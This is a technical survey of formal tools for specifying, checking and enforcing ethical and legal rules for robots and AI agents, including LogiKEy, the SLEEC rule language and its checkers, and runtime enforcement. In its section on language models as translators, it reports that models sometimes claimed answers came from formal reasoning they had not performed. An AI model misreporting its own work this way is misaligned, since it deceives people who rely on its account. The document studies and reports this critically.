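- System E: `O(ψ/φ) := λw. ∀v. ((φ v ∧ ∀y. (φ y → R v y)) → ψ v)`. Here `R v y` means that v is at least as good as y.

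The system E file has about 30 lines, and Benzmüller and colleagues proved on paper that it matches the original logic. The developer loads the file into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The Sledgehammer command sends a statement to several automatic provers, and the Nitpick program searches for a counterexample to it. These tools work for any logic defined in this way, so nobody has to build a new prover for each one.

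The second layer of the example contains two rules from the EU's data-protection regulation and one from a contract:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed the data lawfully, it must keep them, as agreed with the customer.

In the third layer, a company has unlawfully processed the data of a European called Peter. This case has the same structure as Chisholm's story. Benzmüller and colleagues ran queries in both logics, including one about an unrelated person called Mary.

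| Query | Standard deontic logic | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules and facts consistent? | no; a prover derived a contradiction in milliseconds | yes; Nitpick found a model |
| Must someone kill Mary? | yes, proved | no; Nitpick found a counterexample |
| Must the company erase Peter's data? | yes, proved | not in the published file |
| Must it keep them? | yes, proved | not in the published file |

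System E removes the contradiction, but the company needs answers to the two missing queries. The printed rules imply an unconditional duty to *keep* the data, because rule 1 makes processing lawful in the best worlds and rule 3 then makes the company keep the data in those worlds. The theory gives the answer "erase" only if the query includes the unlawful processing as a condition. A developer should therefore test both that the theory is consistent and that it gives the right answer in Peter's case.

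The contradiction also depends on rule 3, which comes from the contract. A lawyer who checked only the two rules from the regulation would miss the contradiction.

LogiKEy can also handle philosophical arguments. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised this argument in an extension of Carmo and Jones's logic. Isabelle verified the main steps, and the automatic provers helped to find and fix some minor errors. The proof relies on axioms that they added to make Gewirth's concepts precise, such as the claim that every purpose requires freedom and well-being. A reader who rejects one of these axioms can therefore reject the conclusion without finding a fault in the proof.

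### Ethical principles as interchangeable modules

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) keeps the logic fixed but lets developers swap the ethical principles. It uses answer set programming, in which a developer writes "if" rules and a solver computes sets of facts that fit all of them. The expression `not p` means that the solver cannot derive p, which makes it easy to write defaults, such as permitting an action unless some rule forbids it.

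Their framework has four modules. An action model simulates what happens, and a causal model records which events led to which. A model of the Good scores events, and a model of the Right determines which actions are permissible. In their example, a doctor must choose one of three experimental treatments for 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
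| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The action model produces these events, and the causal model links the treatment to the deaths and the deaths to the 30 extra cures. The doctor's first model of the Good is based on helpfulness, so each cure counts +1, each death −1 and each unchanged patient 0. The totals are −5 for Alpha, +5 for Beta and +20 for Gamma.

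Berreby and colleagues then replaced only the model of the Good with one based on the right to life. These are the treatments that six of their eight principles permit under each version:

| Principle in the model of the Right | Good = helpfulness | Good = right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (best total) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Benefits versus costs (total not negative) | Beta, Gamma | all |
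| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Ban on killing | none | none |
| Kant's rule about persons as ends | none | none |

The other two principles permit all three treatments in both versions.

Act utilitarianism now chooses Alpha instead of Gamma because the new module treats as good any event that involves people and doesn't violate the right to life. An unchanged patient therefore counts +1, the same as a cured one. Alpha's total becomes 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma. A treatment with no effect on anybody would score 100, more than any of the three.

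Surprisingly, the Kantian module would also forbid a harmless treatment that failed to cure one patient in a hundred. This is because it forbids any action that affects people in a way that isn't the action's aim, and it counts leaving patients unchanged as such an effect.

A naming error in the printed program shows the risk of permitting actions by default. The rule for double effect should forbid any action whose costs outweigh its benefits, but it uses the name `benefitsCosts` for that principle, which is `benCosts` in the rest of the program. The condition therefore never applies, and the program as printed would permit Alpha where the published results forbid it.

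The framework helps a developer see which part of an ethical theory produces a verdict, and it works out causes that a LogiKEy user would have to describe separately. However, it only labels actions as permissible or impermissible and has no operator for duties, so it can't directly express a duty that arises when another is breached. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) adds such duties to answer set programming. It avoids Chisholm's paradox by treating norms as constraints that other considerations may override.

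### What LogiKEy costs

Benzmüller and colleagues recommend that logicians, lawyers, ethicists and practitioners work together to write a new theory. Reusing an existing logic takes less training than defining one. In three runs of a course at the University of Bamberg, small groups of computer science and philosophy students learned the method without needing programming experience. According to Benzmüller and colleagues (2026), the main difficulties were learning Isabelle's syntax, installing it, and understanding a proof once it was found. SLEEC tools can check for conflicts between rules written in a notation closer to ordinary language, but they don't let the user experiment with different logics.

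Speed is a bigger problem for an agent that has to act. In the architecture Benzmüller and colleagues propose, a planner suggests actions and an ethical reasoner approves or rejects them before the agent carries them out. Provers can be quick when a proof exists, as the contradiction in the data-protection case shows. But no procedure can settle every question in higher-order logic, and a prover may search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. In the system E example, the provers searched for a contradiction until they reached the file's 20-second time limit. Nitpick can show that there is no proof if a small counterexample exists.

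Benzmüller and colleagues conclude that machines can reason about broken norms at run time, but leave deployment in cars, smart homes and robots to future work. Until someone measures response times in a working agent, it is safer to use LogiKEy at design time. A developer can settle the important cases in Isabelle and give the agent the resulting rules in a simpler form, with a cautious default for situations the rules don't cover.

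Consistency is also a weak test of a theory's quality. A theory whose only rule is "Never help a passenger in danger" is consistent. Nitpick can show that a set of rules is consistent, and a prover can show what follows from the rules, but people still have to decide whether to accept the consequences.

### The EU AI Act and agents with different duties

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) applies LogiKEy to the Act. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with the Act's requirements. If a provider has reason to think that a system does not comply, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform others. Nitpick found the rules consistent when encoded in Carmo and Jones's logic. The provers derived a duty to inform the authorities about a non-compliant system, and Nitpick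 showed that an absurd duty to kill everyone did not follow from the rules.

To match Chisholm's pattern, Lawniczak and Benzmüller added a rule that providers *must not* take corrective action if a system complies. They concede in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading. On that reading, nothing forbids corrective action and the paradox doesn't arise, so the choice of logic can depend on a legal interpretation that a lawyer should make.

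The Act also gives different duties to providers, importers and authorities, and these were harder to encode. Nitpick found no model for a logic that combines duties, time and agency, presumably because that logic has only infinite models and Nitpick searches finite ones. Of two simpler extensions of Carmo and Jones's logic, one had models with at most two worlds and the other had a one-world model. A one-world model is weak evidence of consistency, because what happens and what ought to happen cannot differ in it.

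### Language models as translators

Language models can now write much of the formal code. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* describes how a model translated a mathematics textbook into 85,472 lines of Isabelle in 24 active days. Ethical and legal texts are harder to translate because they leave more implicit.

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, combined language models with LogiKEy on 103 reasoning problems, many from medical ethics. The model translated a premise, a conclusion and an explanation into formulas, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model revised the explanation, up to three times. The results for GPT-4o, an older model, varied widely with the logic:

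| Logic | Explanations proved valid | Syntax errors | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, without a duty operator | 39.8% | 2.9% | 104 seconds |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 1.9% | 59 seconds |
| System E | 51.5% | 12.6% | 65 seconds |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8% | 5.8% | 50 seconds |

Standard deontic logic did best, even though it is subject to Chisholm's paradox. But no problem category was devoted to duties that follow a breach, so the experiment hardly tested the logic's main weakness.

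A model can also make a proof valid by adding a premise that settles the ethical question. In one problem, a patient confused by fever refuses a life-saving treatment, and the conclusion to be proved is that the doctor ought to treat. In Carmo and Jones's logic, the model added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. Isabelle could then prove the conclusion. A person therefore needs to review every premise that a model adds.

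Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how much legal reasoning depends on unstated premises. They used strict logic to relabel 400 examples, each pairing a contract clause with a possible conclusion. In 71 of them, the conclusion had originally been labelled as following from the clause but did not follow without a further assumption. For example, a clause may limit the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure.

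They then had five language models translate such texts into formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. The solver's answers matched the strict labels 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations and between 42% and 60% of the time with the other models'. Z3 applies logic exactly, so most of the errors probably came from the translations, although some labels were debatable, since two human annotators disagreed on 19% of them. When the models judged the formulas in place of the solver, all five scored higher than it. But they sometimes presented an answer as the result of formal reasoning that they had not carried out, and the answer contradicted the solver's. A developer who uses a model to draft rules should therefore run the solver separately and keep its output, instead of relying on the model's description of what it proved.

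## SLEEC tools: letting ethicists and lawyers write rules that software can check

A lawyer who wants to test a rule in LogiKEy has to learn Isabelle's syntax or trust someone else's translation. A group at the University of York designed a rule language that lawyers, ethicists and psychologists can write themselves. Its rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. They have the form "when this happens, do that, unless…", and several tools can search a set of rules for faults.

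### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes five stages for turning a principle such as privacy into a rule that a robot can follow. Its example is a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot can recognise speech, talk, watch the user through cameras, call a support team, and open or close the curtains.

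In the first stage, the people writing the rules choose the principles that matter for the robot. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven basic duties, which includes justice and avoiding harm. They add principles from laws, professional codes, AI guidelines and local customs, without ranking any of them in advance. For the dressing robot, the relevant principles include autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

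In the second stage, the rule writers give each principle a proxy, something specific that the robot can act on. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy. The rule writers then compare the proxies with the robot's capabilities, because a rule about distress is useless if the robot can't detect distress. Since this robot can control the curtains, the autonomy proxy leads to a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

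In the third stage, the rule writers look for harm that this rule could do. If the user is undressed, open curtains expose them to the street. In the fourth stage, the writers settle this conflict between autonomy and privacy by deciding that privacy matters more here. They then add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces the obligation. If the user is undressed, the robot now keeps the curtains closed and explains why.

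The fifth stage checks the new rule for new problems. A refusal could badly upset the user, which is also a harm, so the rule writers add a second defeater. The finished rule works like this:

| User who asks for open curtains | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| dressed | opens them |
| undressed | keeps them closed and explains why |
| undressed and highly distressed | opens them |

The last row is debatable, since a highly distressed person may be unable to judge whether they mind being seen. Townsend and colleagues suggest another exception for night-time, when an undressed user with the lights off could have the curtains open without losing privacy. They accept that no list of exceptions is complete, and recommend stopping when another round of exceptions would add no confidence.

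### The rule language

SLEEC-TK is a publicly available toolkit for writing and checking such rules. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, explain its language and the theory behind it. A specification first lists events, such as a request, and measures, which are readings that the agent can consult at any time. The rules follow. With some names shortened, their version of the curtain rule looks like this:

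```
when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds
  unless undressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds
  unless distress > medium then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds
```

The keyword `otherwise` adds a fallback for a missed deadline, so the language can express some duties that follow a breach. A ban must have a time limit, because a permanent one would disable the capability. The lawyers, ethicists and other specialists who helped design the language preferred `unless` to nested "if … else" statements, which they found harder to read when a rule had several exceptions.

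Experts who tried the language disliked that a response could not combine two actions. This limit affects the curtain rule. In Townsend and colleagues' version, the robot keeps the curtains closed *and* explains why, but the encoded rule has only the event `RefuseRequest`. A robot could therefore satisfy the rule by refusing the request, then open the curtains a second later. A second rule that forbids opening them until a set time has passed would prevent this.

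### How SLEEC-TK checks pairs of rules

The toolkit translates each rule into tock-CSP, a timed process algebra. A process algebra describes a system by the events it can take part in and their order. In tock-CSP, a special event called `tock` marks the passing of one unit of time, here a second. Suppose a firefighting drone must sound its alarm within two seconds if its camera starts recording near a person. The translation is roughly:

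```
Rule       = Trigger ; Monitoring ; Rule
Trigger    = CameraStart → (if personNearby then Skip else Trigger)
Monitoring = 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

The arrow means "and then", the semicolon runs one process after another, and `Skip` ends a process. The symbol `2 ◀` allows at most two tocks before the next event. The rule therefore waits for its trigger, requires the alarm within two tocks, and then starts again.

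To find conflicts, a model checker called FDR runs two rules side by side. An event that appears in both rules can happen only when both allow it. The rules conflict if they can reach a point where nothing can happen, or where time can pass but no other event is possible. In one example, the drone must go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees. Another rule forbids it to go home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, because its operators may be standing there. FDR found this run:

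| Second | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | battery becomes critical at 20 degrees | drone must go home by second 60 |
| 13 | alarm sounds | drone must not go home before second 313 |
| 60 | first deadline arrives | no event is possible |

FDR also checks for redundant rules, whose restrictions are already imposed by another rule. For example, the alarm rule without a deadline is redundant if the set also contains the same rule with the two-second deadline.

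Once the rules are consistent, the toolkit can compare them with a robot's design in RoboChart, a diagram notation for robot control software. FDR looks for a run that the design allows but a rule forbids. In a simple design for the drone, it found a run in which the alarm sounds near a person, the battery becomes critical a second later, and the drone goes home, which breaks the five-minute ban. As with AJPF's proofs, passing this check doesn't rule out violations caused by faulty sensors or by final code that differs from the diagram.

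### What the experts' trials tested

*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that SLEEC-TK has processed seven specifications with 199 rules in total. Six experts in philosophy, law, ethics and robotics used it in nine case studies in areas such as healthcare, education and transport. Their feedback on its usability was positive overall.

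The 2025 paper gives detailed results for two systems. Five experts wrote rules separately and then discussed them, and the researchers added some of their own.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
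| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts confirmed that every conflict and redundancy was real, though not all were ethical disagreements. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability.

These trials show that specialists can write rules in the language and that the checks find real inconsistencies. They had no comparison group that worked without the toolkit, and they didn't measure whether a robot treated anyone better as a result. They also didn't test whether the formal rules mean what their authors intended. The dressing robot's rule about falls, again with a shortened name, shows why this matters:

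```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assent
  unless emergency
```

In an emergency, the rule doesn't require the robot to call anyone. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain it as meaning that the robot needs the user's assent to call support, except in an emergency, and an English speaker would probably read it that way too. In their formal definition, however, an `unless` clause without a response cancels the duty, and the last clause takes priority. The last line should be `unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes`. The checks for conflict and redundancy don't test for this kind of mistake, and the robot's design passed the check against this rule.

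The rule that the design failed also involves calls for support. If the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to get their agreement to try again. If it can't, it calls support. The engineers had separately required the robot to reach support within one minute. FDR found a case in which a user falls and dressing is then abandoned. The robot has to call about the fall, but the dressing rule blocks all calls to support for two minutes.

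The proposed solution was to relax the one-minute deadline because one expert judged it too strict. A person who has fallen could then wait longer for help because of a rule about dressing. Exempting falls from the two-minute wait would avoid this.

Checking the rules takes time, but developers can do it before deployment. The 21 dressing rules form 49 pairs that share events, and checking them took at most about 38 minutes with the experts' deadlines. With longer deadlines, there are more seconds in which the measures can change, so the search grows quickly. When Getir Yaman and colleagues multiplied every deadline by eight, the redundancy check did not finish within six hours.

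### Faults that involve more than two rules

Checking rules in pairs misses faults that need three rules or a statement of what the rules are for. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built LEGOS-SLEEC to check a whole set at once. It translates the rules into an extension of first-order logic and asks a solver whether any run of events satisfies the resulting formulas. Consider these three rules:

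1. If a dressed user asks for open curtains, open them within 30 minutes.
2. If a user asks for open curtains, signal at once that they will open, unless the user is underdressed.
3. After the signal, open the curtains within 20 minutes.

Rules 2 and 3 together make rule 1 redundant, though neither is enough alone. LEGOS-SLEEC checks this by searching for a run that obeys rules 2 and 3 but breaks rule 1. It finds none, so removing rule 1 would change nothing. If rule 3 allowed 40 minutes, rule 1 would no longer be redundant.

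LEGOS-SLEEC also checks whether rules are too restrictive. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It then has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the people writing the rules want it to stay for at least 30 minutes, they can state this as a desired behaviour, and the solver will find that the rules make it impossible.

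The opposite fault is insufficiency, where the rules permit something they should prevent. The encoded curtain rule above has this fault, because it lets the robot refuse a calm, undressed user's request and then open the curtains anyway. The tool could detect this only if somebody first described the unwanted behaviour.

Eight people with technical and non-technical backgrounds used LEGOS-SLEEC in nine case studies and found 62 issues in 233 rules. This total combines different kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how many a pairwise check would have missed. The tool also shows users which parts of the rules cause a problem, a feature experts had asked for after using SLEEC-TK. A later tool paper, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), presents it as support for teams whose members come from different fields and may have no technical training.

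Fixing a fault in the rules can require giving the robot a new capability. In a case study of ALMI, a home-assistance robot, the rule writers added an event, `AskCallHelp`, to resolve a conflict that arose only in certain situations, according to the Normative Requirements Repository's rule file, *Formalized Requirements in SLEEC DSL language*. If the robot could not already ask, its engineers would have to add that ability.

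SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC can also give different results when checking whether two rules conflict, because they assign different meanings to the same notation. Suppose that when the drone's battery is critical and a person is nearby, one rule requires it to go home and another requires it to sound its alarm. If each rule also mentions the other action in an exception that doesn't currently apply, SLEEC-TK reports a conflict, because each rule blocks the other's action until its own has happened. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a duty doesn't block other actions, so the drone can satisfy both rules by doing both. Developers who move rules from one tool to the other should run the checks again.

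### Turning one rule into several requirements

FRET, a NASA tool, lets engineers write requirements for safety-critical systems in structured English. Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2026), in *SLEECinFRET*, extended it to accept SLEEC rules, so that engineers can manage and analyse ethical and ordinary requirements together. The extension also gives engineers more ways to express timing, such as "until" and "before", and lets them limit a rule to one of the system's modes.

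A SLEEC rule with *n* defeaters has a main condition C<sub>0</sub> with obligation O<sub>0</sub>, followed by exceptions C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub> with obligations O<sub>1</sub> to O<sub>n</sub>. SLEECinFRET turns it into *n* + 1 requirements:

1. C<sub>0</sub> ∧ ¬C<sub>1</sub> → O<sub>0</sub>
2. C<sub>0</sub> ∧ C<sub>1</sub> ∧ ¬C<sub>2</sub> → O<sub>1</sub>
3. and so on, up to C<sub>0</sub> ∧ C<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ C<sub>n</sub> → O<sub>n</sub>

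Whenever C<sub>0</sub> is true, exactly one of these requirements applies. The curtain rule has two defeaters, so it becomes three requirements, which match the three rows of the table near the start of this section. However, SLEEC tools don't all evaluate defeaters in the same order.

### Rules that are consistent but impossible to follow

Requirements are consistent if they can all hold in at least one situation. They are realizable if some implementation can meet them for every possible input. Mirani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot in a care home. Under the home's rule, the robot never has a duty to open a window in freezing weather. A SLEEC rule gives it a duty to open the window when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed, in which case it has a duty not to.

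These rules are consistent because the robot can obey all of them when nobody asks for anything. But they are not realizable, because a dressed resident may ask during freezing weather. The robot would then both have and not have a duty to open the window. FRET returns this case as a counterexample.

Mirani and colleagues repair the SLEEC rule by adding "and it is not freezing" to its main condition. The requirements then pass the realizability check. The repair has a side effect, however, which appears when the duties are listed case by case:

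| Resident who asks | Weather | Duty before the repair | Duty after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| dressed | mild | open | open |
| undressed | mild | do not open | do not open |
| dressed | freezing | impossible to satisfy | no duty to open |
| undressed | freezing | do not open | no duty either way |

In the last row, the privacy rule no longer protects the undressed resident. The home's rule doesn't replace that protection, because having no duty to open a window is different from having a duty to keep it closed. Mirani and colleagues make this distinction, using a separate term, `do_not_open_window`, for the duty to keep it closed. A separate privacy rule with no condition about the weather would preserve the protection. The realizability check can't detect the loss, because removing a duty doesn't make the rules harder for an implementation to satisfy.

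Realizability also distinguishes between events that the agent controls and events that it doesn't. SLEEC-TK reported a conflict between the drone's low-battery rule and the ban on going home after an alarm, but a drone that never sounds its alarm can obey both. The third rule makes the problem unavoidable because it requires an alarm when an operator starts the camera near a person. If the battery became critical ten seconds after the operator started the camera, the drone would have to go home within a minute and also stay away for almost five minutes.

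### Generating tests from the rules

FRET can also generate tests from requirements, and Mirani and colleagues believe that SLEECinFRET is the first tool to do this for SLEEC rules. A test is a sequence of input values with an expected result, usually that a requirement holds or is violated. For the rule "whenever a dressed resident asks in mild weather, the robot has a duty to open the window", the tool can create a sequence in which these conditions are met but the duty is missing, and the expected result is a violation.

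The tool generated 13 tests for the repaired window example. A developer can use them to quickly check an implementation against the written rules, but they carry over any mistake in those rules. For example, no test based on the repaired rule would require the robot to protect an undressed resident's privacy in freezing weather.

SLEECinFRET doesn't check for redundant or insufficient rules, so developers still need LEGOS-SLEEC for those checks. It also doesn't support `otherwise`, so it can't express the duty to call support after an attempt to restart dressing fails. Mirani and colleagues presented it as a demonstration and reported no user study.

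### Inferring duties while the agent runs

The same group has also used SLEEC rules to work out an agent's duties at run time. In *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, Mirani translates the rules into Datalog, a logic language for drawing conclusions from facts. The robot supplies facts such as "the user asked for the window to be opened" and "the user is underdressed", and the program derives the robot's duties from them.

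A monitor generated from the same rules compares these duties with what the robot did. For a duty to call support, it uses this line:

```
violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the monitor reports a violation if the robot had a duty to call and no call was observed. Duties *not* to act are harder. The window rule uses `not_open` for the duty to leave the window closed. Under the same scheme, the monitor would report a violation unless the software explicitly recorded that the robot had not opened the window.

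The Datalog version has no deadlines and treats every duty as immediate. Mirani reports good performance but gives no running times. The group published a fuller account of the inference and monitoring in 2026, which Mirani and colleagues say also leaves out timing. SLEECinFRET handles timing but doesn't generate monitors, so a developer can't yet get timing and monitors from one tool. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* and enforce SLEEC rules while a system runs.

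Developers who want to learn the whole method can start with the tutorial *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026). The tutorial uses the dressing robot to show how to elicit rules, check them, and then check that the robot's design conforms to them.

### Who writes the rules, and what happens when they disagree

Townsend and colleagues want a wide range of people to help write the rules, including users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, developers, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. They argue that this consultation gives the rules their legitimacy.

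The published trials relied on a much narrower group. The five experts in the 2025 study came from psychology, ethics, law and engineering. ALMI helps people with mild motor and cognitive impairments do everyday tasks such as preparing meals. According to the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, its rules were written by four people with expertise in computer science, moral psychology, law and engineering. The page doesn't list any of them as a user or carer. A resident might have objected to the idea of opening the curtains on an undressed person who is distressed enough, or asked for a blind that lets in light.

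When people disagree, Townsend and colleagues ask them to decide which principle matters most in the situation and to record the decision as a defeater, which is an exception to a rule. They can also rate how severely a rule affects each principle, as high, moderate or low. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) applies this approach to a care robot that gives people medication. The robot has to weigh respect for the patient's choices against preventing harm, taking into account how urgent the medicine is. The developers map out the decision with the stakeholders' input and write the exceptions as defeaters.

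This works if the group can agree on an order of importance. Townsend and colleagues don't expect that it always will, and they warn that discussion may reveal deeper disagreements. When it does, they recommend identifying the disagreement and adopting a policy for how to proceed. They don't say who should choose that policy or whether a majority can overrule the person the robot will dress.

The checking tools can't settle these questions because they compare only written rules, not the views of the people behind them. If a carer objects to a rule but never writes an alternative, the software will not detect a conflict. Developers could record such objections with the rule, so that whoever revises it later knows which exceptions people disputed.

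## SLEEC@run.time: enforcing ethical rules on a working robot

SLEEC@run.time makes a robot follow its SLEEC rules while it works. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an enforcer that runs outside the robot's own software, which still plans and carries out the robot's ordinary tasks. The enforcer works out which rules apply at each moment and sends the robot the actions they require.

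The example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. The robot leads exercise sessions, reminds patients to eat, delivers meals and calls staff. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends heart rate, activity and glucose trends to the robot. Nine rules cover matters such as privacy, access to medical data and patients who are asleep at mealtime.

### Three regions

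De Sanctis and colleagues describe the robot's situation using only the facts that matter ethically, such as whether a patient wants privacy. They divide all such situations into three regions.

| Region | Definition | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-respectful | no rule applies | nothing |
| Ethics-critical | at least one rule applies, and some action can put matters right | sends the robot the required action |
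| Ethics-disregarding | the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back | nothing it can do |

A robot can end up in the ethics-disregarding region in three ways. It may have no rules, its rules may not cover an ethical principle or one of the robot's functions, or it may fail to carry out an action that a rule requires.

The ethics-critical region is broader than its name suggests. The robot enters it when a patient rests between exercises, because a rule then requires the robot to show the next exercise. A rule can still apply after the robot has taken the required action. If a patient is in REM sleep at mealtime, the robot informs a nurse and lets the patient sleep, so the situation that triggered the rule continues.

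A bigger difficulty is that the definition of the ethics-respectful region assumes a complete set of rules. If a patient is in trouble and no rule covers the case, the enforcer finds no applicable rule, just as it would if nothing were wrong. The robot is then in the ethics-disregarding region, but the enforcer can't detect this.

### From a sensor reading to an action

The enforcer repeats a loop of four steps, a common design for software that adapts another system while it runs:

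1. **Monitor.** One component reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into conditions that the rules use. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm.
2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, the enforcer runs its model of the rules to find out which ones apply.
3. **Plan.** The same run produces a list of obligations, such as suspending the exercise session and alerting a nurse.
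4. **Execute.** Another component translates the obligations into tasks and passes them to the part of the robot that schedules its work. These tasks override the ones the robot had already planned.

The robot has to reach a stable state before it can safely change what it is doing. A robot carrying a tray might need to put it down first.

The loop works better for duties to act than for bans. An obligation to alert a nurse translates directly into a task, but an obligation not to share a patient's data does not, so the developer has to make sure that the robot's own software can't share the data.

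The robot's behaviour also depends on how the first step turns readings into conditions. A rule may mention a patient who is "particularly distressed", and somebody has to decide which readings count as distress that severe. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose giving such terms a degree between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a user sets 0.8 as the threshold for being dressed. One sock scores 0.12 and a hat 0.11, so a person wearing only these counts as undressed.

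### Rules that run as a program

The enforcer's model of the rules is an abstract state machine, a formal description whose steps have the form "if this condition holds, make these updates". The ASMETA simulator can run this model directly, so developers can use it both for checks before deployment and for enforcement afterwards. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check such models for conflicts and redundant rules.

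A shorter paper by De Sanctis and colleagues illustrates the model with a rule for the firefighting drone from the previous section. When the camera starts, the drone sounds its alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case it goes home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case it has no duty. In simplified form, the model of this rule has three lines:

```
camera starts, nobody nearby            -> sound alarm
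camera starts, person nearby, not hot   -> go home
camera starts, person nearby, hot       -> no duty
```

At most one line of a rule can apply at a time. The simulator runs all the rules in parallel, so one step can produce obligations from several of them. If a rule applies only at certain times, such as mealtime, the model includes that restriction in the rule's first condition.

The model runs on its own server, and a developer can upload a new version while the robot is working, without changing the robot's software or the rest of the enforcer. A rehabilitation centre could therefore adjust the rules for a new ward, or for a patient with particular wishes.

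If a new rule refers to a condition that no earlier rule used, the developer also has to tell the monitor which sensor readings correspond to it. For a new kind of action, the developer has to make a similar addition to the component that creates tasks. The published experiments didn't measure what happens when the rules change during a task. Anyone who can upload a model can also change how the robot treats patients, so developers need to control access to the server.

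### The order of the exceptions

In SLEEC@run.time, as in SLEECinFRET, a later defeater counts only if all the earlier ones hold. De Sanctis and colleagues took this reading from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023), which formally defines each "unless" as an exception to the clause just before it.

In SLEEC-TK, by contrast, Getir Yaman and colleagues let the last defeater take precedence whenever it holds. The two readings give different results for the drone when nobody is nearby and the temperature is 40 degrees. Under SLEEC@run.time, the drone must sound its alarm because the exception about heat only modifies the exception about people, whereas under SLEEC-TK the heat alone cancels that duty.

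Both readings of the English are reasonable. Troquard and colleagues mention in a footnote that the clauses could be grouped differently, and their alternative matches SLEEC-TK's order. But a developer who checks rules with SLEEC-TK and then runs them in SLEEC@run.time may end up enforcing different duties from the ones they checked.

The SLEEC@run.time paper's description of the order of defeaters, "the last one taking priority over the others", could also mislead rule writers. It sounds like SLEEC-TK's reading, but the worked example and the code both require the earlier defeaters to hold.

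### A meal reminder instead of a nurse

The difference matters more for the rehabilitation robot. Rule S5 applies at mealtime and has these clauses:

| Clause | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | patient is not ready to eat | remind the patient to eat |
| First defeater | patient is asleep | wake the patient gently within five minutes, or else alert a nurse |
| Second defeater | patient is in REM sleep | let the patient sleep and inform a nurse |
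| Third defeater | patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) | alert a nurse |

A reader would probably expect the third defeater to protect every patient at risk. Working through the cases for patients who are at risk and not ready to eat gives a different result:

| Patient at risk | Duty in SLEEC@run.time | Duty if the last defeater always wins |
|---|---|---|
| awake | remind the patient to eat | alert a nurse |
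| asleep, but not in REM sleep | wake the patient; alert a nurse if this takes over five minutes | alert a nurse |
| in REM sleep | alert a nurse | alert a nurse |

For a patient who is awake, the first defeater is false, so the model never evaluates the other two. The robot reminds the patient to eat, and S5 does not require it to tell anyone about the risk. The same applies to a patient who wakes up when the robot tries to rouse them. Such a patient usually needs to eat, but low blood sugar can cause confusion, and a confused person may ignore a reminder.

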